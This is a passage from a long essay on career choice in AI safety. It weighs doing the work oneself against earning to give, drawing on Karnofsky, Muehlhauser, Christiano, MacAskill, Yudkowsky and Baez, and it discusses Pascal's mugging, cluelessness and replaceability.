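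Under a power law, each tenfold increase in value makes an action rarer by a constant factor, so large values are still rare but much less improbable than under a normal distribution. In the post's example, one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second kind saves 100 times as many lives but is 1,000 times as rare, so evidence favouring it by only ten to one would make up the difference. Under a normal prior, the evidence needed could be far more than anyone could collect.

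The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to GiveWell, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, just as they should expect that someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next. But he denied that a normal or log-normal distribution suits claims about extreme outcomes. People also often tone down their own estimates, so a reader who adjusts them again may count the same scepticism twice.

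Karnofsky later wrote that he had never meant to rule out existential risk charities in general. He objected to a charity whose main argument was that even a tiny chance of success would be enough. The two sides largely agree on that, but they disagree about how strong the case for a given charity or career has to be. Given the power law, the engineer doesn't have to ignore the figure of 16, but the power law doesn't support that particular number.

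#### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

In 2012 Karnofsky applied his standards to the Singularity Institute, which GiveWell's readers had repeatedly asked it to evaluate. The Institute wanted to work out how to give a powerful AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in reasonable harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky had three main objections:

- Even if 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the design, he put the chance of disaster from switching on such an AI above 90 per cent, because nobody could have tested the theory by experiment first.
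- The Institute seemed to overlook the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool, since it works out a route and displays it for a person to accept or reject. An agent would carry out the plan itself, which Karnofsky considered far more dangerous.
- The Institute's scenario needed many specific things to happen. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

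He also doubted the Institute's competence, citing its lack of impressive endorsements and the theft of more than a fifth of its budget in 2009. He concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would raise the risk. He thought withholding donations would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving. But he considered reducing existential risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors committed to it set money aside for better opportunities.

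Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, conceded many of the complaints about how it had been run. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he argued that even a tool AI needs people who can foresee the consequences of its design. He also argued that developers would not stop at tools, because agents are more powerful and companies would have strong incentives to build them, and that even if six teams were careful, a seventh might not be.

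He also argued for the work without assuming a sudden explosion. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks but won't necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds that they will. Since few people were doing that research and it might take a long time, it should begin at once. According to Muehlhauser, the Institute claimed that the probability of a large impact was "not tiny", so it did not rely on the argument Karnofsky had rejected.

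Later events support part of each case. AI agents that write and run code are now in everyday use, as one would expect from Muehlhauser's point about incentives. But these systems learn much of their behaviour from data, and nobody writes out their goals in the formal way the Institute had in mind. A donor in 2012 could have been right that AI would become dangerous and wrong about which research would help.

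### A tiny chance should not rule a life

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a problem with multiplying small probabilities by large payoffs. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger claims to run our world as a computer simulation and offers to save an unimaginably large number of people in his simulations in exchange for five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough number, the expected number of lives saved is still huge, so a person who always maximises expected value should pay.

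A common defence, that elaborate stories are improbable, isn't enough, because the stranger can make the payoff grow much faster than the story becomes complicated. On one standard way of setting priors, each extra binary digit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so one that takes 20 digits starts at about one in a million. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

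Critics see the same reasoning in the case for an AI safety career. A researcher who averts 10 microdooms has a 99.999 per cent chance of making no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. In 2011 the mathematician John Baez, who was deciding what to work on next, compared such work with teaching mathematics to university students. He said that he might prefer teaching's high chance of doing a small amount of good to a tiny chance of preventing an AI takeover. He did not think that people who chose otherwise were irrational.

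A person who will act on any chance of success, however small, also has no reason to check whether the work is any good. Evidence that a research programme is failing might lower the chance from one in a million to one in a billion, but that would still be enough, so the decision would not change.

Hanson suggested a principled way to refuse the stranger. At most about one person in X can have sole control over the lives of X people. So before looking at any evidence, someone told that they could save X people should give the claim a probability of about 1/X. The expected number of lives saved is then about one, however large X is, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. With it, the offer deserves attention only in proportion to the evidence for it. Evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the stranger is honest than if not would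 make the offer worth about 1,000 lives in expectation.

The penalty can be too strong. In Yudkowsky's continuation of the story, the stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and his victim still refuses to believe him. If the prior is one in a googolplex, no experience a human brain could have would overcome it. The victim later rejects a colleague's well-tested equations for dark energy because they imply that people alive today could affect a googolplex of descendants.

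The numbers are smaller for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky supposed that the reachable universe might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depended on the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. On those numbers, the penalty gives a prior of around 10⁻⁶⁸. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits, and human eyes take in far more than that every second.

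However, it is much easier to see that one lives on Earth than to know that a particular research project will affect the distant future. People make errors in long arguments far more often than once in 10⁶⁸ attempts. Under the leverage penalty, someone can therefore believe that humanity is in an extraordinary position, but has little support for claiming that one person's project is decisive.

Yudkowsky thought that people living shortly before an intelligence explosion should expect to find many medium-sized chances to affect the future, and he did not defend AI safety by appealing to tiny probabilities. He regretted that others had begun to use his phrase "Pascal's mugging" for any charity with high stakes.

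The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on existential risk with voting. If one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would make each of 50 million citizens £100 better off, the vote is worth £500 to the country in expectation. Few people would call the voter a victim of Pascal's mugging, yet the researcher who averts 10 microdooms has a chance 100 times as large.

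A voter is not foolish to act on a small probability, and neither is a pilot who practises for an engine failure. But a career takes decades, compared with an hour for voting, and voters have other reasons to turn out, such as keeping democracy going.

In April 2026 Thornley used another story to show why a high overall risk does not answer the objection. In the story, God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. A 50 per cent chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Thornley thought that AI safety differs from this case because nearly everyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But being distantly connected to such people is very different from being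 able to change their decisions, so this is only a reason to think the chance isn't absurdly small.

One commenter has a stronger reply to the mugging charge. If 10,000 people each avert 10 microdooms, together they lower the risk by 10 percentage points. If they all follow a rule of refusing when their own chance of making a difference is too small, the result is terrible, because nobody does the work and the risk stays as it was. By contrast, paying 10,000 strangers like Yudkowsky's would achieve nothing if the powers they claim don't exist.

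The reply holds only if the total effect is real. If AI safety research can't work at all, 10,000 people working on it will all fail, just as all the payments to the strangers would. The reply also doesn't refute Baez's preference, since he could agree that the world needs 10,000 safety researchers and still want to spend his own life on something he could see working.

### Nobody knows whether the work helps or harms

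All the estimates so far assume that the work is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. Philosophers call the problem of not knowing an act's long-run effects "cluelessness". In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Many generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts also change who meets whom and which children are born, so people cannot foresee most of their consequences.

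Hilary Greaves separated two forms of the problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). In the simple form, nobody has any reason to expect a bad surprise more than a good one. Holding a door open for a stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might letting it close. These possibilities cancel out and a person can ignore them. In the complex form, people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no agreed way to weigh them.

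AI safety work raises the complex form of the problem. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably might prevent an accident. It also makes the systems more useful, which brings in money to build stronger ones, and helps whoever gives the instructions, including a dictator. Public warnings about the power of AI could lead to regulation or attract people who want that power. Critics have accused AI safety researchers and donors of speeding up the companies they feared, and Karnofsky made an early accusation of the same kind in his verdict on the Singularity Institute.

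Suppose the engineer's work will change the risk by 10 microdooms in one direction or the other. With a 60 per cent chance of helping, it averts 2 microdooms in expectation (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and with a 40 per cent chance it adds 2. If the evidence is too weak to narrow the chance to less than that range, the engineer can't say whether taking the job is better than staying at home. Larger stakes don't resolve this, because they multiply the possible harm as much as the possible good.

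The best reply is that the alternatives have the same problem. If the engineer donates to a malaria charity, the people it saves will have children, work and pay taxes. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* notes that the resulting economic growth might make the world more stable, or might advance dangerous technologies faster than society can handle them. Refusing to choose also has unknown effects. If cluelessness is a reason against AI safety work, it is equally a reason against almost everything else the engineer might do, so it can't show that a different career is better.

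Some tasks also have fewer ways to go wrong. For example, an engineer who finds a fault in a company's defences against theft does little to make its models more capable. Greaves later raised the possibility of focusing on work aimed directly at the long-run future, because its most important effects are more likely to be the intended ones. These considerations can help people choose between projects, but they leave more uncertainty than the microdoom figures imply.

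Very large stakes can make such doubts seem unimportant. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the calculations behind those stakes, such as Bostrom's, in which a tiny reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives, contain three errors.

The first is to count the total risk over the whole future, which makes that risk seem easier to reduce than it is. Muehlhauser's reply quotes Bostrom's assumption that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, which is ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity must keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. A project that makes this century safer therefore reduces the total risk very little unless later centuries would be extremely safe anyway.

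Thorstad's second criticism is that these calculations ignore the risk that remains after a project succeeds. Let each century that humanity survives be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Raising the chance of surviving this century by d is therefore worth d × v/r, which is smaller the more dangerous people think the future is. If r is 20 per cent and ten billion people live in each century, averting one microdoom is worth 0.000001 × 10 billion / 0.2, or 50,000 lives. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives would make it worth ten billion lives. Removing this century's risk entirely, so that d equals r, is worth only v, the value of one extra century.

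The third criticism is that the largest estimates assume the population will stay close to the maximum that the Earth or the galaxy could support, although people may choose to have fewer children.

Defenders answer that the risk may not stay at 20 per cent. If humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and will be very safe afterwards, surviving the present is worth far more than one century. One reason to expect this is Muehlhauser's argument that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent all other existential catastrophes for billions of years. Thorstad considers the arguments for such a change inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that they don't need to be conclusive, since a 1 per cent chance of enormous stakes still has enormous expected value. In the example, 1 per cent of ten billion lives is 100 million, which is 2,000 times 50,000.

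Someone persuaded by the Pascal's mugging objection will reject this answer, because it again multiplies a small probability by a vast payoff. A person can avoid the dispute by counting only people now alive, because the value of the work then doesn't depend on how safe later centuries are. They would still have to judge whether the work averts microdooms or adds them.

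## The case for doing the work oneself

Someone who thinks their contribution would probably help still has to choose between giving labour and giving money. The main argument for labour is that some kinds of work are hard to buy. Paul Christiano (2013), who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, modelled this choice in draft notes. The model applies to any project a person wants to support, and his example was a banker who might join the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity.

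### The break-even donation

In the model, a person can work on the project and produce value V each year. Or they can take an unrelated job, donate S each year, and let the project hire someone else, whom Christiano calls Alice. She produces V' a year and costs S', which is roughly what she could earn elsewhere. The donation pays for S/S' people like her, so funding is better only if

V' × S / S' > V

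Suppose the software engineer from the earlier example would do 100 units of useful work a year, and Alice would do 80 for a salary of $200,000. (All the inputs to the model here are invented.) To make up for not doing the work, the engineer would have to donate 100 × $200,000 / 80, or $250,000 a year. This is more than Alice's salary because it would take 1.25 people like her to do the engineer's work.

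| Engineer's yearly donation | People it hires | Work they do (units) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.75 | 60 | Work |
| $250,000 | 1.25 | 100 | Either |
| $400,000 | 2 | 160 | Fund |
| Any amount, if nobody suitable will take the job | 0 | 0 | Work |

In the last row, the project can't turn money into work, so the engineer should do the job however much they could earn. Shortages are usually less extreme. If the project had to offer Alice $400,000, the break-even donation would rise to $500,000.

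Dividing both sides of the condition by S gives V'/S' > V/S. The choice therefore depends on comparative advantage, and general ability hardly matters. If the engineer were 50 per cent better at both jobs, V and S would both rise by half and the better choice would stay the same.

In the model, one and a quarter people fully substitute for one, but each extra employee also takes up colleagues' time. If training and managing either person took 40 units of work a year from the team, the engineer would add a net 60 and Alice a net 40, and the break-even donation would rise to $300,000. Christiano guessed that this was a mild reason for unusually productive people to work directly and for less productive people to earn money to donate, though he didn't think the guess was robust.

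### Skills and motivation

Christiano thought two considerations mattered most, and they point in opposite directions.

One reason to fund the work instead is that only a few skills would help any given project, so someone with a particular talent is more likely to find an employer who will pay for it than to find that the most important problem needs it. And if a task needs someone with 30 years' experience, a newcomer should pay an expert to do it, even if the donation covers only a small part of the expert's salary.

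Christiano called this a large consideration but not an overwhelming one, because he thought many projects were nearly as important as the best and that skills transferred fairly well between them. He also pointed out that it doesn't apply to someone who chooses finance only because it pays well, since that person has found a high salary rather than a job that suits them unusually well.

In AI safety, this reason to earn may be weaker than it was in 2013. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said in a podcast episode by Robert Wiblin that the field no longer needs only theorists, mathematicians and policy specialists, and that it can probably use whatever skills a person has. But someone with useful skills may still not find a job opening.

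People who care about a goal also do work that is hard to buy. They work harder in ways that no manager can check, and they are more creative and flexible. If Alice took the job only for the salary and did 50 units of work instead of 80, the break-even donation would rise from $250,000 to $400,000. Christiano believed this effect was quite large in practice, though perhaps no larger than that of enjoying one's work.

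How much it matters to do the work oneself depends on the task. In a discussion on ceselder, a blog that had argued for earning to give, one reader compared vaccinating children with solving technical problems. A charity can buy vaccines and hire local people, who can easily learn to give them and will often work for less than a foreign volunteer would need. The reader guessed that some technical problems would benefit more from new teams trying different approaches than from more money for existing teams. Donors can fund new teams, but only if there are people able to form and lead them.

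Christiano expected a real talent for a lucrative career to be fairly obvious. He therefore suggested that people unsure of their comparative advantage give more weight to motivation, and he tentatively recommended direct work to them.

That advice assumes that the engineer cares more about the project than Alice does. If plenty of capable people already want to work on it for its own sake, a donor can hire someone equally motivated. Christiano accepted this and concluded that some of the enthusiasts should earn money to pay the others. If the project needs two people working for every one who funds them, the third of the group with the strongest comparative advantage in earning should fund the rest.

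### Why high earnings can mislead

A common argument for earning to give was that a talented young person could expect to make $20 million over a career in finance or technology, far more than it costs to employ several researchers. Over 40 years, that is $500,000 a year. If the engineer donated all of it, the project could hire two and a half people like Alice, who together would do 200 units of work, twice as much as the engineer would.

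Christiano asked why someone as capable as the engineer would work as a researcher for $200,000 if they could make $500,000 elsewhere. If that person insisted on $500,000, the engineer's donation would pay for only one researcher of equal ability, which is no better than the engineer doing the research.

Christiano thought that people who expect a better bargain than this are usually mistaken. They may overestimate their own future earnings or underestimate the difficulty of the project's work. They may also assume that good researchers are cheap to hire because they accept low pay. Christiano had seen many people turn down jobs at at least twice their salary because they loved research. Money alone won't attract them, so a project that wants to hire them has to offer work they find just as appealing.

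Funding the work can do more good than doing it oneself if the donor differs from other people in certain ways. For example, someone who gets as much satisfaction from donating as from doing the work can leave the enjoyable job to a person who values it more. Someone prepared to work 80 hours a week may also do more good by earning, but only if long hours add more in the paid job than they would in the project. And someone willing to give away a high salary has an advantage as a donor over people who would take a pay cut for the cause but would never give away a high salary.

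### Comparing oneself with the marginal hire

The engineer could ask the project whether it would prefer their labour or $150,000 a year. Christiano saw several problems with relying on the answer.

The engineer's future earnings and usefulness are both uncertain, and they tend to rise together because a more capable engineer will probably be better at both jobs. The engineer and the employer each know only some of the relevant facts. If they estimate earnings and usefulness separately, errors in the estimates can determine which job looks better.

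The employer also has a reason to name a high figure. An employee's work goes to the project, whereas a donor can change their mind or give to someone else, a freedom that benefits the engineer but not the employer.

Christiano preferred to compare the engineer with the marginal hire, the best person the project could recruit with a little more money, and ask whether the engineer has a comparative advantage in the project's work or in earning. In a large organisation, the least suitable current employee is a reasonable guide to what the marginal hire would be like.

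He suggested estimating how well the banker would do the charity's work, finding out what people who do such work equally well usually earn, and comparing that with a realistic forecast of the banker's income. Suppose people who would be as good as our engineer at AI safety work typically earn $300,000 in industry. The engineer's advantage is in earning if they can make $400,000, but in safety work if they can make only $250,000. In a close case, an unusually strong commitment to the goal would count in favour of the safety work.

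Employers have put dollar figures on the value of recent hires. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a survey of about 25 organisations. The survey asked how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire stopped working for three years, for them or for anyone else. The amounts were very high. But the question concerned someone already in the job. An employer could value that person at a million dollars and still have had a second applicant who was nearly as good, so the figures don't show how much an applicant adds by taking the job.

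### Whether someone else would do the job

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), argued for earning money to donate on the grounds that someone else might take the charity job if the donor did not. He imagined a graduate, Sophie, who can work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 and donate $100,000. As a doctor she would save ten lives a week, but the next candidate would save nine, so she would save only one more life a week by taking the job. By contrast, it is very unlikely that anyone else would make her donations.

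MacAskill guessed that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating. He multiplied three factors:

- The donation would pay for two charity workers, a factor of 2.
- A donor can choose a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one where the graduate would have worked, a factor of 10.
- Half of the good the graduate did as a charity worker would have happened anyway, another factor of 2.

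If Sophie can work for the charity she would fund, the factor of 10 disappears and the advantage of donating falls to 4. The first factor assumes that people as good as Sophie will work for $50,000. If they would want the $150,000 she could earn, her donation would pay for only two-thirds of a worker, and the advantage would fall to 4/3. So for someone who can get a job at an organisation they consider among the best, most of the advantage of donating depends on the organisation hiring equally good people cheaply, which Christiano doubted it could do.

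Comparing Sophie with one replacement is also too simple. Benjamin Todd, in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), pointed out that each replacement starts a chain. If the runner-up takes Sophie's post, they leave or turn down another job, which someone else may take, and so on. Suppose the runner-up would save six lives a week in another charity job that would otherwise stay empty. If Sophie takes the first job, the two of them save 16 lives a week. If she declines, the runner-up takes it and saves nine. Sophie therefore adds seven lives a week by taking the job, not one.

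80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded, suggested in its revised advice on replaceability that job applicants ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Where that is impractical, 80,000 Hours advised them to focus more on how well the job suits them, what skills they would gain, and how much good the organisation does.

An employee of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, wrote on ceselder that they were confident some software developers who hadn't applied for the role would have been significantly better at it. If one of those developers had taken the job, the employee might well have done other useful work or donated more. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that believing "someone else will do it" can keep the best candidates from applying.

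#### How good the second-best candidate is

Having more applicants for a job seems to make each one easier to replace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested this by drawing simulated applicants at random from two distributions of ability.

With a normal distribution, the gap between the two best applicants shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the first choice is a modest setback. A log-normal distribution is more like that of incomes, with a few people far above everyone else. A larger pool is then more likely to contain someone exceptional, and the gap between the top two grows, which can make the best applicant harder to replace.

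The gap grows only if ability varies enough. With a narrower log-normal distribution, it stays constant. 80,000 Hours did not know which distribution fits real jobs, and cited some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex work such as medicine. People who would be very bad at a job or are overqualified for it seldom apply, so real applicants may differ less than the model assumes. Employers also misjudge applicants, which reduces the advantage of their first choice.

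Even if the top applicant is irreplaceable, few people will be that applicant. If ability is normally distributed, someone two standard deviations above average has about a 10 per cent chance of being the best of 100. When an organisation hires ten people at once, the difference made by hiring the tenth depends on the gap between tenth and eleventh place, which in the log-normal model was only a twentieth of the gap between first and second.

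#### When the post would stay empty

Christiano's model treats the engineer as a volunteer living on savings, so nobody else would be hired if the engineer declined. Suppose instead that the project has $200,000 for one salary and would hire Alice if the engineer declined. Alice would do 80 units of work a year and the engineer would do 100, so the engineer would add only 20 units a year by taking the job. A $50,000 donation could match that.

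If the post would otherwise stay empty, the engineer adds the full 100 units of work. A donation is also worth less in that case, because a project that can't fill one post probably can't fill a second. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that nobody suitable is available. Suppose also that the engineer could donate $150,000, which buys 60 units of work if there is someone to hire and nothing otherwise.

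- Taking the job adds 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 44 units.
- Donating adds 0.7 × 60 = 42 units.

Taking the post and donating are equally good when the chance of an empty post is about 29 per cent. At 10 per cent, donating is worth 54 units and taking the post 28. This ignores other uses for the money, such as buying computing power, which would favour donating. So before choosing, the engineer needs to know whether the project has turned away people it would have liked to hire, or has failed to find any.

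### A few more years of wages

In December 2025 Lydia Nottingham argued for direct work on the assumption that an intelligence explosion is near. She was replying to Celeste, who writes ceselder and had recommended earning to give to nearly everyone who is neither a genius nor a saint. Celeste's example was a technology worker in London who lives modestly and donates the rest of their income.

Nottingham expected AI to take over such a job within about two to six years, so a worker who hoped to donate $1 million over a lifetime might donate only $100,000 to $300,000. She also expected much more money from other sources. Jeff Kaufman had written in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that Anthropic's employees, many of whom are sympathetic to effective altruism, might soon have billions of dollars to give. Nottingham thought the investment fund Situational Awareness LP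 might produce billions more, and that funding could grow faster than people's knowledge of how to spend it.

In Christiano's model, a $300,000 donation pays Alice for a year and a half, which produces 120 units of work. The engineer would produce 600 units by working for six years, so donating looks like a poor choice unless Alice would otherwise have filled the engineer's post. In that case, the engineer adds only 20 units a year, or 120 in total, and the options are equal. Even with only a few years left, the choice between working and donating depends on whether someone else would do the job.

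AI could also replace people who work on safety. An AI able to do a software engineer's job at a bank could probably do much of a software engineer's job on a safety team. Nottingham's answer was to concentrate on what AI will not supply by default: good judgement, the ability to manage people and research, skill in coordinating groups with different interests, and close familiarity with the most advanced AI. She accepted that a technology job might be worth taking if it taught these things. Her argument therefore supports direct work that teaches them, but not all direct work does.

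Kaufman drew a different conclusion from the same expectation about Anthropic's employees. He considered dipping into his savings because he thought money given before theirs arrived would do much more good. Someone who replied to Nottingham objected that the whole argument assumes an intelligence explosion will happen soon, and added that a technology worker could pay for other people's careers in AI safety.

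Nottingham's most useful suggestion was that creating a job that does good, or converting an existing job into one, is much better than taking a job that already does good. An academic could redirect a post towards important research, or a founder could start an organisation with venture capital. This avoids much of the dispute about replaceability, because the academic's predecessor would probably not have done that research, and the founder's investors would probably not have given the money to a safety charity. In *Lydia Nottingham's Quick takes* (2025), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one academic replied that they already planned to take this approach.

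She added to the thread in February 2026 that people at effective altruism conferences talk too much about getting a job and too little about becoming "significantly better than the second-best candidate". This fits the 2019 hiring model, in which the clearly best candidate adds far more than one who barely gets in. But not everyone can be that much better, so this advice for individuals can't be a plan for a whole field.

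### More applicants than places

Many more people want to work in AI safety than there are places for. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made offers to 126 of them, or 5.7 per cent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Mentors ranked another 63 people highly enough for the waiting list.

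Many of these applicants presumably care about AI safety, so a donor would not have to hire people motivated only by money. That undermines Christiano's main reason for doing the work oneself. In a group of 126, the last person to receive an offer is probably only slightly better than the first person on the waiting list, so someone who expects to be near the cutoff is probably easy to replace.

A donation may not create more places, though. MATS has about 100 mentors for roughly 120 fellows, so a larger programme would probably need more mentors as well as more money. If the field has too many beginners and too few people able to supervise them, the case for direct work is much stronger for an experienced researcher than for a new graduate.

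*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that each programme turns away hundreds of people and sometimes thousands, including some who would have been a good fit if there had been more places. It warns that repeated rejection may drive people out of the field entirely. If so, the chain of replacements in Todd's argument can end with the first person displaced. When the engineer takes the last place on a safety team, the runner-up may do no safety work at all, and the engineer adds little more than the difference between what the two of them would contribute in that job.

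Rejected applicants can also start the work without being hired. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* was written by someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. It concludes that entry-level positions had become practically impossible for entry-level people to get. It advises others in the same situation to stop applying and begin the work, if they expect powerful AI soon, can motivate themselves and have enough savings.

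Such a person is the volunteer in Christiano's model, but probably less productive than they would be on a team. If the engineer could do 30 units of useful work a year alone, the break-even donation would be $75,000. An engineer able to give $150,000 would do better to keep their job and donate, whereas someone able to give only $20,000 might reasonably work alone for a year or two. Applying for jobs requires a much smaller sacrifice than either. 80,000 Hours encourages people to apply even for jobs they don't expect to get, because an offer is usually worth many times the effort of applying, and the engineer can keep earning and donating in the meantime.

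The remaining option is a job at a company that doesn't specialise in safety, where direct work may achieve very little. An engineer hired to build products will be expected to spend most of their time on them, and the company may reject safety measures that make those products slower or less capable. If the job leaves a tenth of the engineer's time for safety, they do about 10 units of useful work a year. A donation of $25,000 would match that, even before subtracting any harm done by their product work. An academic who can choose their own research questions has a much better chance of making an ordinary job useful.

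## The case for earning money and funding others

By 2011 the Singularity Institute was asking most of its supporters for money. That year, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *So You Want to Save the World* that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers had to solve several technical problems before superintelligent machines arrived. He thought only a limited number of researchers could do this. He therefore advised most readers to donate to an organisation working on the problems, such as the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and told them they could do more good as a "philanthropic banker" than as a charity worker or researcher. He added that capable researchers might also contribute by working on the problems directly.

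Muehlhauser's argument works only if some capable people would do the research but have no one to pay them. A shortage of talented researchers is not in itself a reason to give money, because a donation achieves nothing under Christiano's break-even test if there is nobody suitable to hire.

That was plausible at the time, and such people earned low salaries. As of 2013, the Institute had never paid anyone more than $99,000 in a year, so a banker who gave away $400,000 could have covered four salaries at that level, ignoring other costs. Neolithic offered an engineer $180,000 or more in 2026, and the same donation would cover at most two salaries at that level. Some researchers also could not be hired at any realistic salary. People in the field later reported that paying university professors to work on problems that didn't interest them had not been very successful.

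### The Institute's appeals

The Institute wanted small donations as well as large ones. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile app company, promised to match every donation made until 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. In *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, Tallinn explained that he was following the Institute "across 10 time zones" because he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. Readers of Less Wrong, the discussion site that carried the appeal, reported gifts ranging from £10 to $13,200. The largest equalled about 3 per cent of the $432,139 the Institute had received in gifts in 2009.

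A match doubles a gift only if the matching donors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something less useful. If Tallinn and Evans would have given the Institute $125,000 anyway, a student who donated $100 raised its funding by only $100.

One reader gave away everything in their bank account, $2,700, which started an argument about whether others should do the same. A defender supposed that a donor had a 3 per cent chance of losing their job within a year, which would cause serious hardship if they had no savings. On those numbers, giving everything away is worthwhile unless the hardship is more than about 32 times as bad as the gift is good (0.97/0.03). A critic thought that eviction and ruined credit would easily be that bad, and that the donor could build an emergency fund first and still give nearly as much over a lifetime. The critic was right about anyone who hopes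 to donate for decades, since a person who never recovers financially can't make the later gifts. The reader who gave the $2,700 also had stocks, bonds and a secure job, so they didn't face the risk that the other two were arguing about.

### Only two legitimate occupations

*Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky* contains answers that Yudkowsky filmed on 11 December 2009 to questions Less Wrong readers had submitted and voted on. One reader had heard him say at a conference that he might have become a science fiction writer, but that people ought to do what needs doing rather than what is most fun. The investor Peter Thiel had then said he wished string theorists would move to research on AI or ageing. The reader asked whether the only legitimate occupations for an intelligent person were working on the Singularity, or getting rich in finance and giving away everything beyond the bare cost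 of living, and, if so, how Beethoven fit into that view.

Yudkowsky's answer was yes, and he saw no reason to limit the claim to intelligent people. But he didn't want donors to live on the minimum. Someone who earned $500,000 could live on $50,000 and give away $450,000, or live on $100,000 and give away $400,000. He thought the second was probably better because more people would follow the example. Nine people who give $400,000 each provide $3.6 million, the same as eight who give $450,000, so the second option raises more money if it attracts more than one extra donor for every eight. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no donor on Wall Street gave away anything close to these proportions.

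He argued that money represents labour, so a person who works for an hour at what they do best and donates the pay has, in effect, donated an hour of work. In another answer he said this is a good trade only if the donation buys more useful work than the donor could have done in the same time. He advised people who were best at inventing the mathematics of AI to join the Institute, and those who were best at investment banking to stay in banking. He expected about nine people in a metaphorical basement to do the decisive work, with everyone else supporting them.

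Many supporters nevertheless wanted to give something other than money. Yudkowsky thought this was partly because people treat paid work and favours differently, and often become less helpful when somebody offers them a dollar. If he was right, direct work attracts people partly for reasons unrelated to how much good it does. But feelings also affect results, because someone who loses interest in a cause after three years of donating would have contributed more in a job that held their attention.

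On Beethoven, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not need more art at the expense of work on AI. He called the period "crunch time for the entire human species", but admitted that very few people could live as though they believed it, and that he wasn't one of them. So he was describing what would do the most good, and did not expect people to follow it strictly.

He also thought much more money could do harm. If the cause became fashionable and attracted billions of dollars, he expected prestigious newcomers to produce bad research and drown out the sensible people. His advice to bankers was for a field that spent very little, and he might not have given the same advice about a field with rich funders.

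### A mathematician who chose something else

John Baez faced this choice in 2010, when he gave up his research on quantum gravity and n-category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and began interviewing people to help him decide what to do next. Yudkowsky, one of his interviewees, pointed out that millions of bright people already worked on the environment, so Baez would add more in a less crowded field.

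A reader of *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* assumed that Baez would ignore the interview. Baez replied that it had helped persuade him not to do environmentalism "in the customary sense", but that he wanted his new work to use the mathematics he had spent 40 years getting good at. Another reader suggested that someone who can't work directly on a problem could earn as much as possible and donate.

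Whether that would have been better for Baez depends on how much of his skill would have carried over to a well-paid job. Banks hire mathematicians, but most of what made him unusual was expertise a bank would not have paid for, and he would have started that career decades late. Muehlhauser's advice is much better suited to a graduate who has not yet specialised than to a professor.

In *What To Do* (April 2011), Baez wrote that he was putting his effort into the Azimuth Project, which he had founded to bring together scientists and engineers "interested in saving the planet", according to Physics World's *Web life* (2016). He was developing a mathematical theory of networks that he hoped would help people understand complex systems. He admitted that the project might fail, but thought it was at least trying something new. This is a reasonable reply to the point about crowding, because someone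 doing unusual work in a large field may add more than someone doing the usual work in a small one. It does not show that network theory was worth more than AI safety, and Baez said he was not satisfied with his answer.

One reader felt that accepting the argument for AI safety would mean giving up everything else in life. Carl Shulman, who had written papers for the Singularity Institute, replied that the same reasoning would apply to charities in poor countries, since donating to them can also save lives. Yet most members of Giving What We Can still have families, hobbies and other projects. A professor in Baez's position could have kept working on the environment and donated a tenth of his salary to AI safety.

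### The general case for donating

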